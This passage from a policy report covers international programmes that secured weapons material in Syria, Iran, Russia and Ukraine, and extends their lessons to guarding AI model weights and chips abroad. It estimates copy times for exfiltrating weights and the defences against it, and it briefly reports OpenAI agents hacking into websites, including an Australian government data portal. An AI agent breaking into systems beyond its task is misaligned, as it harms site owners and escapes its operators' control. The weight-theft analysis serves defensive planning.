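The mission still made Syrians safer than if Assad had kept the 1,300 tons of chemicals. They could no longer be used in attacks or captured by the armed groups that were overrunning parts of the country. But, as Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* points out, the destruction also reduced the pressure on Assad, while part of the programme stayed outside international supervision.

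### Syria after Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government had good reasons to cooperate with the OPCW. The new officials had not run the chemical weapons programme they inherited, and many of their supporters had been its targets. They also wanted sanctions lifted. Western countries made full cooperation one of the conditions for lifting sanctions and giving economic aid, according to *Syria's Unresolved Chemical Weapons Threat*, a study by the Alma Center, an Israeli research centre.

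OPCW teams began visiting sites in Syria in March 2025. Assad had declared 26 locations linked to chemical weapons, but the organisation had information on more than 100 others. By May 2026 it had visited more than 20 sites, collected 19 samples and interviewed former weapons experts. At that pace it would need about six more years to visit the remaining sites, although it could presumably skip some as the evidence improved.

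The visits soon confirmed that the old declaration was incomplete. Samples from decaying, buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents. In May 2026, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs, rockets and other munitions, along with chemicals and equipment. According to Defence24, Syria's representative to the OPCW said there were more than 70 munitions and that the finds also included ingredients for sarin. Syria amended its declaration in June.

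A more worrying discovery was that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site in the Aleppo area. The Syrian army opened an investigation. Whatever the cylinders contained, their disappearance shows the risk of a long search. Someone can remove items before they are secured, and inspectors may not know what to look for if the items were never in an inventory.

Documents have helped to fill the gaps. Syrian officials gave the OPCW 34 sealed boxes in January 2026 and three more in March, and the March boxes alone contained more than 7,500 pages. The Syrian minister for emergencies told the organisation's annual conference that the total had passed 100,000 pages by late November, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026). The OPCW's head announced there that a team had found more suspected weapons equipment earlier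 that month, almost two years after Assad's fall.

In August 2026 the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 unfilled aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions it had seen destroyed in Syria since 2014. This was progress, since someone could have filled the bombs later, but it removed less danger than destroying bombs filled with sarin would have. In a September letter reprinted in *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026), chemical weapons experts estimated that Syria had destroyed just over half of the weapons found in May.

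### Access and money in 2026

The Syrian government now lets inspectors in, but it can't always keep them safe. OPCW staff left the country on 17 March 2026 after credible threats against several locations. They resumed their missions once security improved, with a large deployment in early May. Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014* reports that Syria's ambassador to the United Nations complained in September that Israeli attacks had stopped the destruction work completely at times and forced inspectors to cancel visits. This is one party's account, but the OPCW's own suspension confirms that fighting and threats could interrupt the work.

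Explosives also obstruct access to Syria's chemical sites. The HALO Trust, a mine-clearance charity, told the UN Security Council in March that the sites needed to be surveyed and the routes into them cleared. It also asked donors to train Syrian teams and to pay the running costs of the new national mine action centre until the government could afford them, according to Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). Donors usually find it easier to pay for equipment than for another government's salaries, but mine clearance depends on keeping staff employed from year to year.

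In October 2025 the OPCW's Executive Council allowed faster destruction on site in exceptional cases. This could spare Syrian teams from transporting leaking shells, but it could also hinder prosecutions, because investigators cannot examine a shell after it is destroyed. The OPCW therefore wants each method to preserve evidence of chemical attacks as well as protect workers and the environment.

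Syria set up a task force called "Breath of Freedom" to coordinate help. Daily Sabah's *Türkiye to help Syria eliminate Assad regime's chemical weapons* (2026) reported in March that Turkey had joined. TRT Haber's *Türkiye, Suriye'deki kimyasal silah kalıntılarının imhası için kurulan görev gücüne katıldı* lists the other members as the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Canada, Qatar and the OPCW's secretariat. The members are expected to train and equip Syrian search teams, and to help store or destroy what the teams find. Participants at a February workshop in Ankara had worked out packages of support, but much of this was still under discussion in late November. Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting* reports that Germany and Syria were discussing training, and that the Syrian delegation wanted a joint timetable for finishing the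 inspections and destruction. On 25 November the minister for emergencies met the task force's members and appealed for more support, according to *Syria calls for support to eliminate remnants of ousted regime chemical weapons* (Jeles, 2026).

Funding for the OPCW's work in Syria looks adequate for one year at a time. In May the OPCW had €15.8 million available for 2026 and needed another €1 million. It was looking for €12.5 million for 2027. Germany had given €2 million the previous December, as the German Foreign Office announced, and the European Union had promised a further €4.45 million, according to The New Region's *EU bolsters OPCW efforts to dismantle Assad-era chemical weapons in Syria* (2025). The amount needed for 2027 is nearly twice those two contributions combined. Since 34 countries and the EU have given to the current Syria fund, the loss of one donor might be manageable.

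The OPCW's regular budget is less secure. The United States was a member of the task force whose work the OPCW had to verify, but it had not paid the $17 million it owed the organisation for 2026, nearly a fifth of the $90 million budget. The OPCW's financial advisers warned in July that the organisation might have to cancel or postpone inspections from mid-August.

On 9 July 2026 the OPCW's Executive Council voted to restore Syria's suspended rights, as the Qatar Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026) announced, so Syria has already received one of the rewards it wanted. Less than two months earlier, the OPCW had reported that Syria had not completed any of the steps demanded in 2020. Member states had changed the rule for restoring the rights in November 2025 so that the council could take account of any progress.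 Continuing to punish the new government for Assad's refusals would have been odd, but the council also gave up a means of pressing Syria to finish its declaration.

Former weapons experts are a smaller part of these plans than they were of the programmes in Russia. An OPCW assessment of Syria's needs lists equipment, outside expertise, training and the minimum conditions for visiting sites, but its main headings do not include civilian jobs for people who worked in Assad's programme. Inspectors need these people to explain the documents and find the hidden sites, while the government is prosecuting those responsible for chemical attacks and has made dozens of arrests. The experts who could help most may therefore have the strongest reason to stay silent. Civilian jobs might make some of the less culpable experts easier to find and more willing to talk, but many Syrians would object to paying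 them.

### Iran: dilution without a documented aid programme

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in early 2026. In June, American officials read out the text of an interim agreement under which the United States and Iran would negotiate over Iran's enriched uranium. They would accept, at minimum, dilution on site under IAEA supervision, according to AFP's *US Says Iran Agrees To Dilute Uranium Under Peace Deal* (2026). The text also mentioned a plan for at least $300 billion to rebuild Iran, but an American official said this did not oblige Washington "to ever pay a cent". AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) adds that the agreement would waive sanctions without ending them permanently.

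None of this is threat reduction assistance as defined here. Sanctions relief and reconstruction money can reward a state for giving up uranium, but they do not pay for diluting it or help guard it. The published terms also do not include work for Iran's nuclear scientists.

The closest thing to assistance appears in a proposal from November 2026. *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran* (Weiss, 2026) describes it, citing the Saudi news channel Al Arabiya. Iran would dilute its uranium enriched to 60 per cent, possibly with a third country's help, and could go on enriching to 3.67 per cent. It would also recover between $6 billion and $9 billion of its frozen money. The report was unconfirmed and did not specify what the third country would do or who would pay for it.

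Diluting Iran's uranium would be physically similar to diluting Russia's weapons uranium. By the same formula, bringing each kilogram of 60 per cent uranium down to 3.67 per cent would require about 19 kilograms of natural uranium, which contains 0.7 per cent uranium-235. But Russia shipped its diluted uranium to the United States. If Iran kept both the diluted uranium and working centrifuges, it could enrich the material again, so inspectors would have to stay for years. In April President Trump claimed that Iran had accepted a plan for joint teams to recover the uranium and take it to America, which would have avoided this problem. Iran's foreign ministry disputed his account.

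### What the successes have in common

The table leaves out Iran because no programme has begun there. It has separate entries for each government of Libya and Syria because the answers changed when their rulers fell.

| Case | Who governed | Who consented | Inventory | Safety of sites and people | How long the money lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany from 1945 | Four occupying powers | No German government; some specialists signed contracts, others had no choice | Captured records | Occupying troops in control | Years, as wages from the victors |
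| Iraq from 2003 | The occupiers, then new Iraqi governments | At first, the occupiers themselves | Good for uranium, poor for munitions and people | Looting, detention and killings | Planned to 2006; actual spending hard to trace |
| Libya, 2003–2011 | Qaddafi | Qaddafi | Incomplete for chemical weapons | Mostly safe until the uprising | Until war interrupted the work |
| Libya after 2011 | Weak and later rival governments | The recognised government | Better, after new declarations | Often unsafe | Until the chemicals were destroyed in 2018 |
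| Syria, 2013–2014 | Assad, in part of the country | Assad, under threat of air strikes | Incomplete | Civil war | Until the declared chemicals were destroyed |
| Syria since December 2024 | A new government | The new government | Under reconstruction | Improving, with interruptions | Nearly covered for 2026; €12.5 million sought for 2027 |

The clearest successes are the removal of Libya's nuclear equipment, Syria's declared chemicals and the last Libyan chemicals. In all three cases, a government that could give access agreed to the work, and donors knew roughly how much they had to move. The same was true of the removal of uranium from Kazakhstan. Removal limited how long governments had to keep their promises and donors had to keep paying.

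Removing chemicals does not seem to have required the whole country to be safe, since Syria's were shipped out during a war and Libya's last stock during another. The donors needed a guarded route to a port for a few months. Scientists need somewhere safe to live for much longer, which may be why Iraq's disorder did so much damage to a programme meant to retain them. The donors could also remove a useful amount of material without a complete inventory, although they could not then tell how much was left.

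These patterns are suggestive, but there are too few cases to show which condition mattered most. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and the table has only six cases. The conditions also tend to occur together. Libya in 2004 had a functioning government, a consenting ruler and safe laboratories, while Iraq in 2003 had an occupation, looted sites and frightened scientists. Comparing the two cannot show whether a better inventory or longer-lasting funding would have saved the Iraqi programme. The tasks also differed, since flying out centrifuge parts is easier than finding acceptable work for a thousand people.

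Looking only at successes is also misleading. Every successful programme had consent, but in Iraq the occupiers could approve their own programme and it still seems to have accomplished little. Donors may also have chosen countries where the work looked feasible, in which case good conditions would explain both the choice and the success.

Syria before and after December 2024 is the best comparison, because the country, many of the sites and the inspecting organisation stayed the same. Inspectors learned more after a new government gave them access to the archives and undeclared sites, which supports the view that the recipient's willingness matters a great deal. But the main civil war ended at the same time, and the new rulers wanted sanctions relief and had no attacks of their own to conceal. Any of these changes could account for some of the improvement.

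## What happened when donors or recipients withdrew

Between 2010 and 2014, the Russian government withdrew from one programme after another, and the United States could no longer monitor most of what it had paid for. In January 2026 the United States, a donor, announced that it would leave the science centre in Kyiv. Both kinds of withdrawal test a programme's sustainability, which is whether the recipient maintains the results after the donor's money ends.

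### Russia leaves in three steps

On 11 August 2010 President Dmitri Medvedev announced that Russia would leave the ISTC in Moscow. Over 17 years the centre had given out more than $850 million in grants. About 76,000 scientists, most of them Russian, had received some of the money, according to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates*. The future of some 342 projects was uncertain for nine months after the announcement. In June 2011 Russia agreed to let every approved project finish before it gave its six months' notice, and promised to leave by 2015. It left that year, and the centre moved its headquarters to Kazakhstan.

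The agreement behind the CTR programme lapsed next, in June 2013. The United States had offered Russia an extension in mid-2012 that kept most of the 1992 terms, but Russian officials indicated that October that they were prepared to let the agreement lapse. A few days before it lapsed, the two governments signed a narrower protocol under a multilateral agreement on nuclear clean-up in Russia. European donors had used that multilateral agreement for a decade to settle questions of liability and tax.

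The Congressional Research Service explains that Russia's Defence Ministry took no part in the new arrangement. This ended American help with scrapping missiles and with moving and guarding warheads, as well as the joint chemical weapons projects. The US Energy Department could still help to secure nuclear material, recover radioactive sources and convert research reactors to fuel unsuitable for bombs.

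This lasted 18 months. In December 2014, after Russia had invaded Ukraine and the United States had imposed sanctions, Russia ended nearly all of the remaining nuclear security work. The Americans had expected to keep helping Russian sites until January 2018.

### Reasons on both sides

Russian officials considered the ISTC's work in their country finished because most of the Soviet-era scientists had retired or died and the state was spending more on science than it had in the 1990s. Russian and Ukrainian institutes had told GAO much the same in 2007, so the officials' reasons had some basis.

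Russian security agencies also worried that the centre exposed the country to military and commercial spying, and officials had long complained about its tax-free status. The ministry that coordinated Russia's participation had become Rosatom, a state corporation that sold nuclear power stations abroad. Rosatom competed with companies from the countries that financed the centre, so it had a commercial reason to keep those countries' representatives out of its laboratories.

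Glenn Schweitzer, the ISTC's first executive director, argued that the donors had treated Russia as a recipient for too long, when it wanted to be a partner. The American offer of 2012 supports his argument, since it asked Russia to accept most of the terms it had signed when it was bankrupt, even though its economy had since recovered. People GAO later interviewed also expected Russia to insist on equal status in any future work. But a partnership would not have removed the fear of spies. Russia accepted different terms in 2013, and they lasted only a year and a half. Better terms might have prolonged the cooperation, but they probably would not have survived the war in Ukraine.

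The Russians who gained most from the programmes had too little political influence to save them. Many scientists supported the ISTC, but few people in the Kremlin listened to them. Lisa Bergstrom points out in WMD Junction that by 1986 half the members of the Soviet Politburo had worked as scientists or engineers, but by 2010 veterans of the security services held much of the political power. A donor may win support in the laboratories it pays and still lose the programme if the security ministries see only its risks.

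American support was weakening as well. The US spent about $1.65 billion on threat reduction worldwide in 2013, but the administration requested only $1.25 billion for 2015. Some of the fall may reflect finished projects. In 2014 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop threat reduction spending in Russia until Russian forces had left Ukraine and Russia was complying with two arms control treaties. Congress then largely barred the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department's nuclear security agency, from funding new work in Russia starting in the 2015 budget year.

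The Secretary of Energy could waive the ban, but by early 2020 no secretary had. Congress had meanwhile made waivers harder to justify by requiring an urgent nuclear threat in Russia and the agreement of the Secretaries of Defense and State. The ban had little effect on Russia, which had already refused most of the help, but it deprived the United States of information. NNSA told Congress in 2019 that without even modest contracts it could not directly monitor security at the sites.

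The invasion of Ukraine explains only the last of these breaks, because the first two came before it. By 2013 Russia had left or limited the programmes that gave foreigners the most access to its scientists and military sites.

### What GAO could find out

In February 2020, GAO published a study of what remained of the American work at 25 Russian nuclear sites. Its auditors interviewed officials from the Energy, State and Defense Departments, staff of six national laboratories and six outside experts. They also read the American project teams' final reports on all 25 sites. Russia refused to let them speak to its officials or to people at the sites, and the Central Intelligence Agency did not provide the threat information they requested. Many of the interviewees had worked on the projects and so had reason to judge them favorably.

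They agreed that the work had made the sites much safer. Nobody could say how much of the plan was complete, because NNSA did not have full records. One team estimated that 90 per cent of the work at its site was done, and other sites were further behind. At one site, workers had not finished installing several kilometres of fencing, guard towers and sensors. Russian staff planned to complete the job, but the Americans could not return to check that they had. At another, Russia's withdrawal stopped a $300,000 software update for the alarm station and a $1 million project to move the guards closer to what they were guarding. NNSA had already set the money aside.

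The project teams had also rated each site on seven aspects of sustainability, such as training, spare parts and whether managers knew what the equipment cost to run. The last ratings, mostly from 2012 to 2014, included about 50 percent more high scores and about half as many low ones as the ratings GAO had reported in 2010. Many sites still had low scores. The teams' most common worries included slow guard forces, too little testing and uncertain funding. Some cameras and monitors from the early years were already obsolete.

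The outside experts feared theft by insiders most. They thought Russian managers would keep up defences against intruders but neglect the measures that stop an employee from walking out with uranium. One expert noted that the security services had tightened their control of the closed cities, which may have reduced the danger for a time. The same expert also worried that sites would come to rely on guards and let their accounting of nuclear material deteriorate.

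This is informed opinion about sites that few Americans had visited for five years. Some of those interviewed believed that Russia was paying enough for security, while others doubted it. The best direct observations dated from 2014 or earlier. The United States formally had the right to inspect equipment supplied under the 1992 agreement until June 2016, but that right was of little use once Russia stopped cooperating.

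The United States had spent more than $1 billion on these sites but could no longer tell whether the upgrades had lasted. They may have lasted well, so the study is not evidence that they failed after the Americans left.

### The centre in Kyiv

The STCU had a wider membership than the American programmes in Russia. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United States signed its founding agreement in October 1993. The European Union later took Sweden's place, and Uzbekistan, Georgia and Azerbaijan joined as recipients, according to NTI. Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center* (2026) puts the centre's total spending at more than $470 million on nearly 2,400 projects.

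The centre still pays for civilian research, but it now also trains people to handle chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, and since 2022 it has looked for ways to support Ukrainian scientists displaced by the war. Androshchuk (2026) reports in the Ukrainian journal *Science and Science of Science* that funding for its projects reached a record $53.9 million in 2024. The war increased demand for the centre instead of closing it, nearly the reverse of what happened to the programme for scientists in Iraq. Ukraine had kept a working government and its institutes, and the donors were on its side.

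Androshchuk admires the projects but complains that Ukrainian authorities have no data on what the country gained from them or on the resulting patents. He blames this partly on the terms the government accepted in 1993. His complaint suggests that even a friendly recipient can come to feel that foreigners are getting the best of its science.

### Allegations about Ukrainian laboratories

In 2022 Russia's Defence Ministry accused the STCU of distributing Pentagon grants for research on biological weapons. The Russian state outlet Sputnik repeated the charge in *Trump Pulls Plug on Ukraine’s Pentagon-Linked Bioweapons Web* (2026). The ministry cites documents that Russia says it obtained during the war. It also names people at the centre and cites more than $350 million in funding from the US State and Defense Departments, as well as research on the microbes that cause plague and tularaemia.

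Parts of this are true and were never secret. The Pentagon was one of the centre's main sponsors, according to Androshchuk. It also ran a large, public programme to improve safety at laboratories that handle dangerous microbes and to detect disease outbreaks. By 2014, that programme accounted for nearly 60 per cent of the CTR budget request.

The money, the names and the choice of microbes cited in Russia's accusation are not evidence of weapons work. A laboratory that studies plague has to keep plague bacteria, and a donor that wants to prevent their theft has to deal with that laboratory. Canada paid $360,000 for a biosafety training centre at Ukraine's Mechnikov anti-plague institute. The European Commission spent about €200,000 on protecting the national collection of microbe strains, including cameras and controls on who could enter. Such measures would be expected in a programme to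 prevent theft, though they do not rule out secret work elsewhere in a building. To support its accusation, Russia would need to show something like mass production or munitions.

*U.S. Withdraws from Nonproliferation Center in Ukraine* (Koblentz, 2026) calls the allegations unfounded and part of Russia's effort to justify its invasion. The centre's governing board unanimously condemned them, and Western governments rejected them. Denials from the accused are weak evidence, but Russia has the burden of proof, and its published case does not meet it.

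Other donors should expect similar accusations. Protective work on microbes uses many of the same materials and skills as weapons work, and military funding makes suspicion easier to spread. Publishing each project's purpose, staff and results would help, but it would not stop a government that wanted a pretext. Ukraine's poor records of what the STCU's projects produced probably made the charge harder to answer.

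### The American decision of January 2026

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the US government to leave 66 international organisations. The official text in the Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists the STCU among the bodies outside the United Nations. The ISTC is not on the list.

The administration gave general reasons for withdrawing. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) describes all 66 as no longer serving American interests. The administration did not make a serious argument for closing programmes of this kind, which is that the task for which governments founded the centre is nearly over. A weapons scientist who was 30 when the Soviet Union collapsed turned 65 in 2026. But the war has put a new generation of Ukrainian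 specialists out of work or in danger. Two unnamed Western officials quoted in Kyiv Post's *Trump Pulls US Out of 66 International Bodies, Including Ukraine Nuclear Watchdog* warned that the decision could leave sensitive materials less secure. They may have overstated the centre's role, since most of its money has gone to research and training.

The order required American agencies to take immediate steps to leave as soon as possible, but set no date. Russia had to give the ISTC six months' notice, and NTI describes the two centres' founding agreements as identical in substance. If the same period applies to the Kyiv centre and the United States gave notice in January, US membership ended in July 2026. Neither the order nor the White House's summary mentions a notice, so it is unclear whether the United States has legally left. The order also covers funding, which matters more in practice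 than legal membership.

The founding agreement, reprinted in the National Research Council's *Agreement to Establish a Science and Technology Center in Ukraine* (1996), calls for rules on how to allocate the centre's property if a member withdraws.

The European Union still funds the centre, and Canada was funding a radiation detection system for the Chornobyl zone, worth up to about $4.3 million and due to run until 2026. Androshchuk also counts 276 outside partners that have financed 630 projects worth more than $124 million, and argues that this mix of funders protects the centre from political change. He is probably too optimistic, because the centre is still fragile if many of its funders depend on one government's goodwill. The partners he names include Boeing, General Electric and other American companies, which came through a State Department programme. The US National Science Foundation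 led another recent project, to support joint research, with money from the US Navy's research office and the National Academy of Sciences.

### Work that continued in 2026

The United States continued some threat reduction work. In August 2026, NNSA (2026) announced that a team from the Los Alamos laboratory had removed part of a disused cancer treatment machine from a facility in Guatemala in May. The part contained cobalt-60, a highly radioactive metal that a thief could use in a "dirty bomb", which spreads contamination with ordinary explosives. Guatemalan agencies helped with transport, logistics and security. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency then took the cobalt-60 to secure storage in the United States.

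Guatemala was neither a rival nor a country emerging from a recent war, and removing one medical source is a small job compared with securing a Russian plutonium store. But like the removal of uranium from Kazakhstan in 1994, the operation left nothing to guard, so no later dispute between the governments could undo it. An administration that distrusts international organisations can approve such an operation without committing to anything afterwards.

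### Features that helped work to last

Where dangerous material has to stay, someone must pay to protect it every year. This cost can be easy to overlook when a donor supplies the equipment. Suppose a donor installs cameras worth $2 million that last ten years. The site then needs to save $200,000 a year to replace them, on top of paying for repairs and electricity, and a manager who has never paid for cameras may not realize this until they fail. One expert told GAO that Russian sites with their own income, for example from selling medical isotopes, found it easier to fund security. Others feared that managers would cut security early in a recession because it earned nothing. A donor could reduce this risk by requiring the recipient to take over part of the running costs before the donor leaves, and by checking that the site's budget includes the money.

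Cost sharing also gave some work political protection. After 2014 NNSA continued to exchange technical advice with Russia's civilian nuclear regulator and supported improvements to 11 regulations. This was possible despite the ban because NNSA did not regard the work as assistance, since the two sides shared the costs and both benefited. The work was also among the least intrusive, which may explain its survival equally well. The improved rules did not guarantee better security, since outsiders knew little about whether sites obeyed them and believed that the fines were negligible. Equal cost sharing was also sometimes impractical, because Russian sites often could not afford to send their staff to a workshop. A partnership of equals might therefore still need one partner to pay most of the costs.

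Having several donors helps when they can act independently. The ISTC continued after Russia left, and the STCU can continue with European funding, though probably with fewer projects. The security work at Russian nuclear sites depended on an understanding between two governments, and either could end it alone. More donors would not have helped there, because Russia, the recipient, ended the work.

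A planned exit protects people and projects from a sudden stop. Russia's slow departure from the ISTC, though acrimonious, let scientists finish work that donors had already approved. The nuclear security programme also had an end date, which Congress had moved from 2013 to 2018, but Russia left three years before the new date. The programme kept much of its value because the Americans had closed the worst gaps in the early years and left much of the preparation for Russian control until later. When it ended early, most of the sites had better doors and fences, but the habits needed to catch a dishonest employee were less well established.

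## Securing AI models and computing hardware in another state

The methods that donors used to guard and remove weapons material suit some parts of an AI capability much better than others, because weighing uranium can reveal a theft, while copying a model's weights leaves the original file unchanged. None of the proposals or official talks discussed below involves one state paying to guard another's models or data centres, so the case for doing so rests largely on analogy with the weapons programmes.

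### What a donor could count, guard or take away

The table applies four tasks from those programmes to the parts of an AI capability other than its people.

| Asset | Inventory | Guarding in place | Removal | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Practical for large stocks, using serial numbers and delivery records | Fences, guards, location checks | Practical | Easy to witness, but the owner can buy more |
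| Data centres | Easy, since they are large and use a lot of power | Much like a nuclear site, plus control of network connections | Only the equipment inside | Possible, but it may cut off civilian users |
| Weights | Only the copies that somebody admits to | Encryption, limited access, slow outgoing connections | Moves one copy | Nobody can prove that no copy survives |
| Methods | No complete list, because some are tacit | Secrecy, until someone publishes or leaves | Not possible | Not possible |

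Chips are the closest AI equivalent of uranium because they come from a concentrated supply chain and a developer needs thousands of them to train a leading model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, at about $500,000. At that price, 1,000 H100s would cost a donor about $31 million, roughly what Kazakhstan received for its uranium.

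But Kazakhstan could not easily replace the uranium, whereas a state that sells its chips can spend the money on new ones. A buyout would help only if exporters also restricted sales to that state. Offering more than the market price would encourage people to buy chips to sell to the donor. Chips also lose value as better ones appear, so removing them would gain the donor a few years at most.

### How long it takes to copy a model

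Suppose a model has a trillion parameters (the numbers in its weights), each stored in two bytes. The file is then 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second can copy it in 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. A thief who would accept a slightly worse model could first round each number to half a byte, which cuts the file to a quarter of its size and the copying time to about 67 minutes.

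One defence is to limit the data centre's outgoing traffic. At 10 megabits a second, the full file would take 18.5 days to leave and the rounded one 4.6 days, which gives the operator a chance to notice. Many people could still use the model, because 10 megabits can carry more than a million characters of text. But the full 2-terabyte file also fits on a pocket-sized drive, which a radiation detector at the gate would not pick up. Guards would have to search people, and the operator would have to limit who could access the file.

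Removing chips from the country does little to stop a thief who already has the weights from running the model, because the thief could rent enough chips elsewhere. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the full model needs at least 25 of them to run and the rounded version needs at least 7.

The United States took six months to negotiate its umbrella agreement with Russia, and the uranium in Kazakhstan stayed in its warehouse while officials made plans. A donor that started negotiating after a coup would almost certainly be too late to protect a model. The agreement, the encryption and the limits on outgoing traffic would have to be in place beforehand.

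Even perfect security would protect a country's lead in AI for only a limited time. Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that if the United States paused its AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. MacCarthy and Schonander point out in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) that almost all Chinese models are open source, so anyone can download their weights. If both are right, someone who fails to steal a leading American model could download something comparable about half a year later. The six-month estimate is rough and a year old, and the gap may be wider for particular skills.

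Half a year can still be valuable. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software. It said it would not release the model publicly, but gave selected organisations access so that they could strengthen their own systems first. By July, the scheme covered 150 organisations in 15 countries. A thief who took the weights in the first week would have removed most of that head start.

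Someone can also copy much of a model's capability without obtaining its weights. American officials accuse Chinese companies of "distilling" American models, which means training a model on another model's answers. Someone doing this looks like an ordinary customer, so a donor could pay for excellent security for the weights and still fail to prevent it.

### A data centre in a state that is losing control

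In a hypothetical case, a government falls, and its capital has a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips. A local company owns the building, while a foreign developer rents most of the chips and keeps the weights of an unreleased model there. Organisations do rent chips across borders. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in data centres outside China, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

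Protecting the model's weights is the most urgent task in the first few hours, and no foreign team could arrive in time to help. Local staff would have to cut the outgoing connections. The developer, working from abroad, would cancel passwords and withdraw the encryption keys so that a thief could not read a stolen file. It would also have to shut the model down, because a running model's weights are unencrypted in the chips' memory. A donor can help with this stage only in advance, for example by paying for the key system and practice drills.

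In the first week the donor would pay for guards and electricity. A hundred guards at $1,000 a month each would cost $100,000 a month. Electricity could cost far more. If the chips and their cooling use 14 megawatts and the public grid fails, diesel generators would burn about 84,000 litres a day, which would cost $84,000 at a dollar a litre. The sensible course is to switch off most of the chips, which also prevents a militia or a dishonest employee from using them, and keep power for the locks, the cameras and any services that hospitals or banks depend on.

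In the weapons programmes, a donor usually negotiated with one government. Securing AI models and hardware would require agreement from the government, the company that owns the building and the developer that rents space in it, and there might be a dispute over who the legitimate government is. The owner can hire guards for its building, but it cannot authorise foreign soldiers or waive the country's customs rules. The developer may object to foreign officials inspecting machines that hold its data, and would certainly object if the officials came from a rival state.

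In the second and third weeks, staff would take the inventory by comparing the serial numbers on the machines with the delivery records, much as inspectors at Iraq's main nuclear site compared the remaining uranium with their earlier lists. They should count the storage drives before the chips, because a missing drive might hold a whole model, while a missing chip is a loss of about $31,000. Looters may value the chips more, since they can sell them easily, and may wipe the drives without knowing what was on them.

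By the fourth week, the donor could decide whether to remove the hardware. The 10,000 chips would weigh about 160 tons in their servers, assuming eight chips per 130-kilogram server, and a few large transport aircraft could carry them. The chips would have cost about $310 million new. The owner might welcome a fair offer if it expected to lose them anyway. Removal would end the risk to the chips, but copies of the weights might survive even if the donor destroyed the drives carefully.

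It is less clear that the donor should pay for much of this. The developer has a strong commercial reason to protect its model, and the owner has one to protect $310 million of equipment. Public money would therefore largely replace what the companies would have spent (S is high, in the terms of the earlier discussion of fungibility). Aid could also create moral hazard, because companies might build in riskier countries if they expected a foreign government to rescue their equipment. Charging operators a fee in advance, like an insurance premium, would reduce both problems. Aid is easier to justify for a data centre that a poor government owns, or for public services that no company would pay to keep running.

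Export licences could provide the access right. A seller has most leverage before the chips leave, so it could require the buyer to report where they are and to admit an emergency team under stated conditions. A new government might refuse to honour the buyer's promise. The seller would rely less on that promise if the chips reported their own location or stopped working unless their permission was renewed.

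### What a strong rival might accept

Russian institutes accepted American money and inspections in the 1990s because they were almost bankrupt. But China is investing heavily in its own AI companies, so a donor would need to offer something that China could not buy. The $400 million that Congress first authorised for the Nunn-Lugar programme would buy about 12,800 Nvidia H100 chips, far fewer than the largest data centres hold.

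*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* provides a way of sorting the candidates. The study identifies four risks in working on AI safety with a rival:

- The research may make AI more capable everywhere. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is a safety technique that also improved performance.
- The rival's capabilities may grow faster than those of the state that is ahead.
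- The work may reveal secrets. Tests of whether a model can help to make a biological or nuclear weapon, for example, draw on sensitive knowledge about such weapons.
- One partner may use the cooperation to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in equipment that they develop together.

The study concludes that research on verification and on shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation because it is relatively safe to share. The study does not compare the benefits of different areas, so it does not show how much danger cooperation in these two would remove.

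Security methods are the most obvious help to offer, since they correspond to the fences and cameras that the United States installed in Russia. After the presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of best practices to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". But a Chinese company that publishes its weights does not need to protect them from theft, and MacCarthy and Schonander warn that China would see pressure to restrict open models as a backdoor attempt to hold back its industry. The advice would therefore help mainly with models that Chinese developers or the Chinese state keep private. A donor might not want those models to be harder to steal, because its own intelligence services might be trying to gain access to them.

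How much detail the donor gives also matters. Washington, for example, was willing to describe simple nuclear locks but not to help with complex ones. General advice, such as limiting how fast data can leave a network, reveals little. A joint review of a particular Chinese data centre would show the Americans its weaknesses and show the Chinese what American experts look for.

The United States could similarly share its testing procedure with China while withholding its questions about weapons. It could explain how long testers try to get dangerous help from a model, what software they give the model, and what result leads the developer to add safeguards. Chinese experts could write their own questions. The results would be hard to compare, because one country's questions might be easier, but each country would at least know what kind of testing the other was doing. Bessent said in November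 that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

Warning each other about incidents would cost states almost nothing. In 2026 the American company OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents, programs that carry out online tasks on their own, had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The Straits Times cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how the United States or China would assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

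A telephone line solves only part of that problem, because a government that had ordered the attack could send the same reassuring message. To be believed, a government that had not ordered it would have to hand over records of what the agent did, which might reveal the model's capabilities and the weaknesses it had found. The two governments could agree on the minimum to share before an incident, when even that would be easier to negotiate than during one. This could include the time of the attack, the systems affected and proof that the agent had stopped.

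### Checking by counting chips

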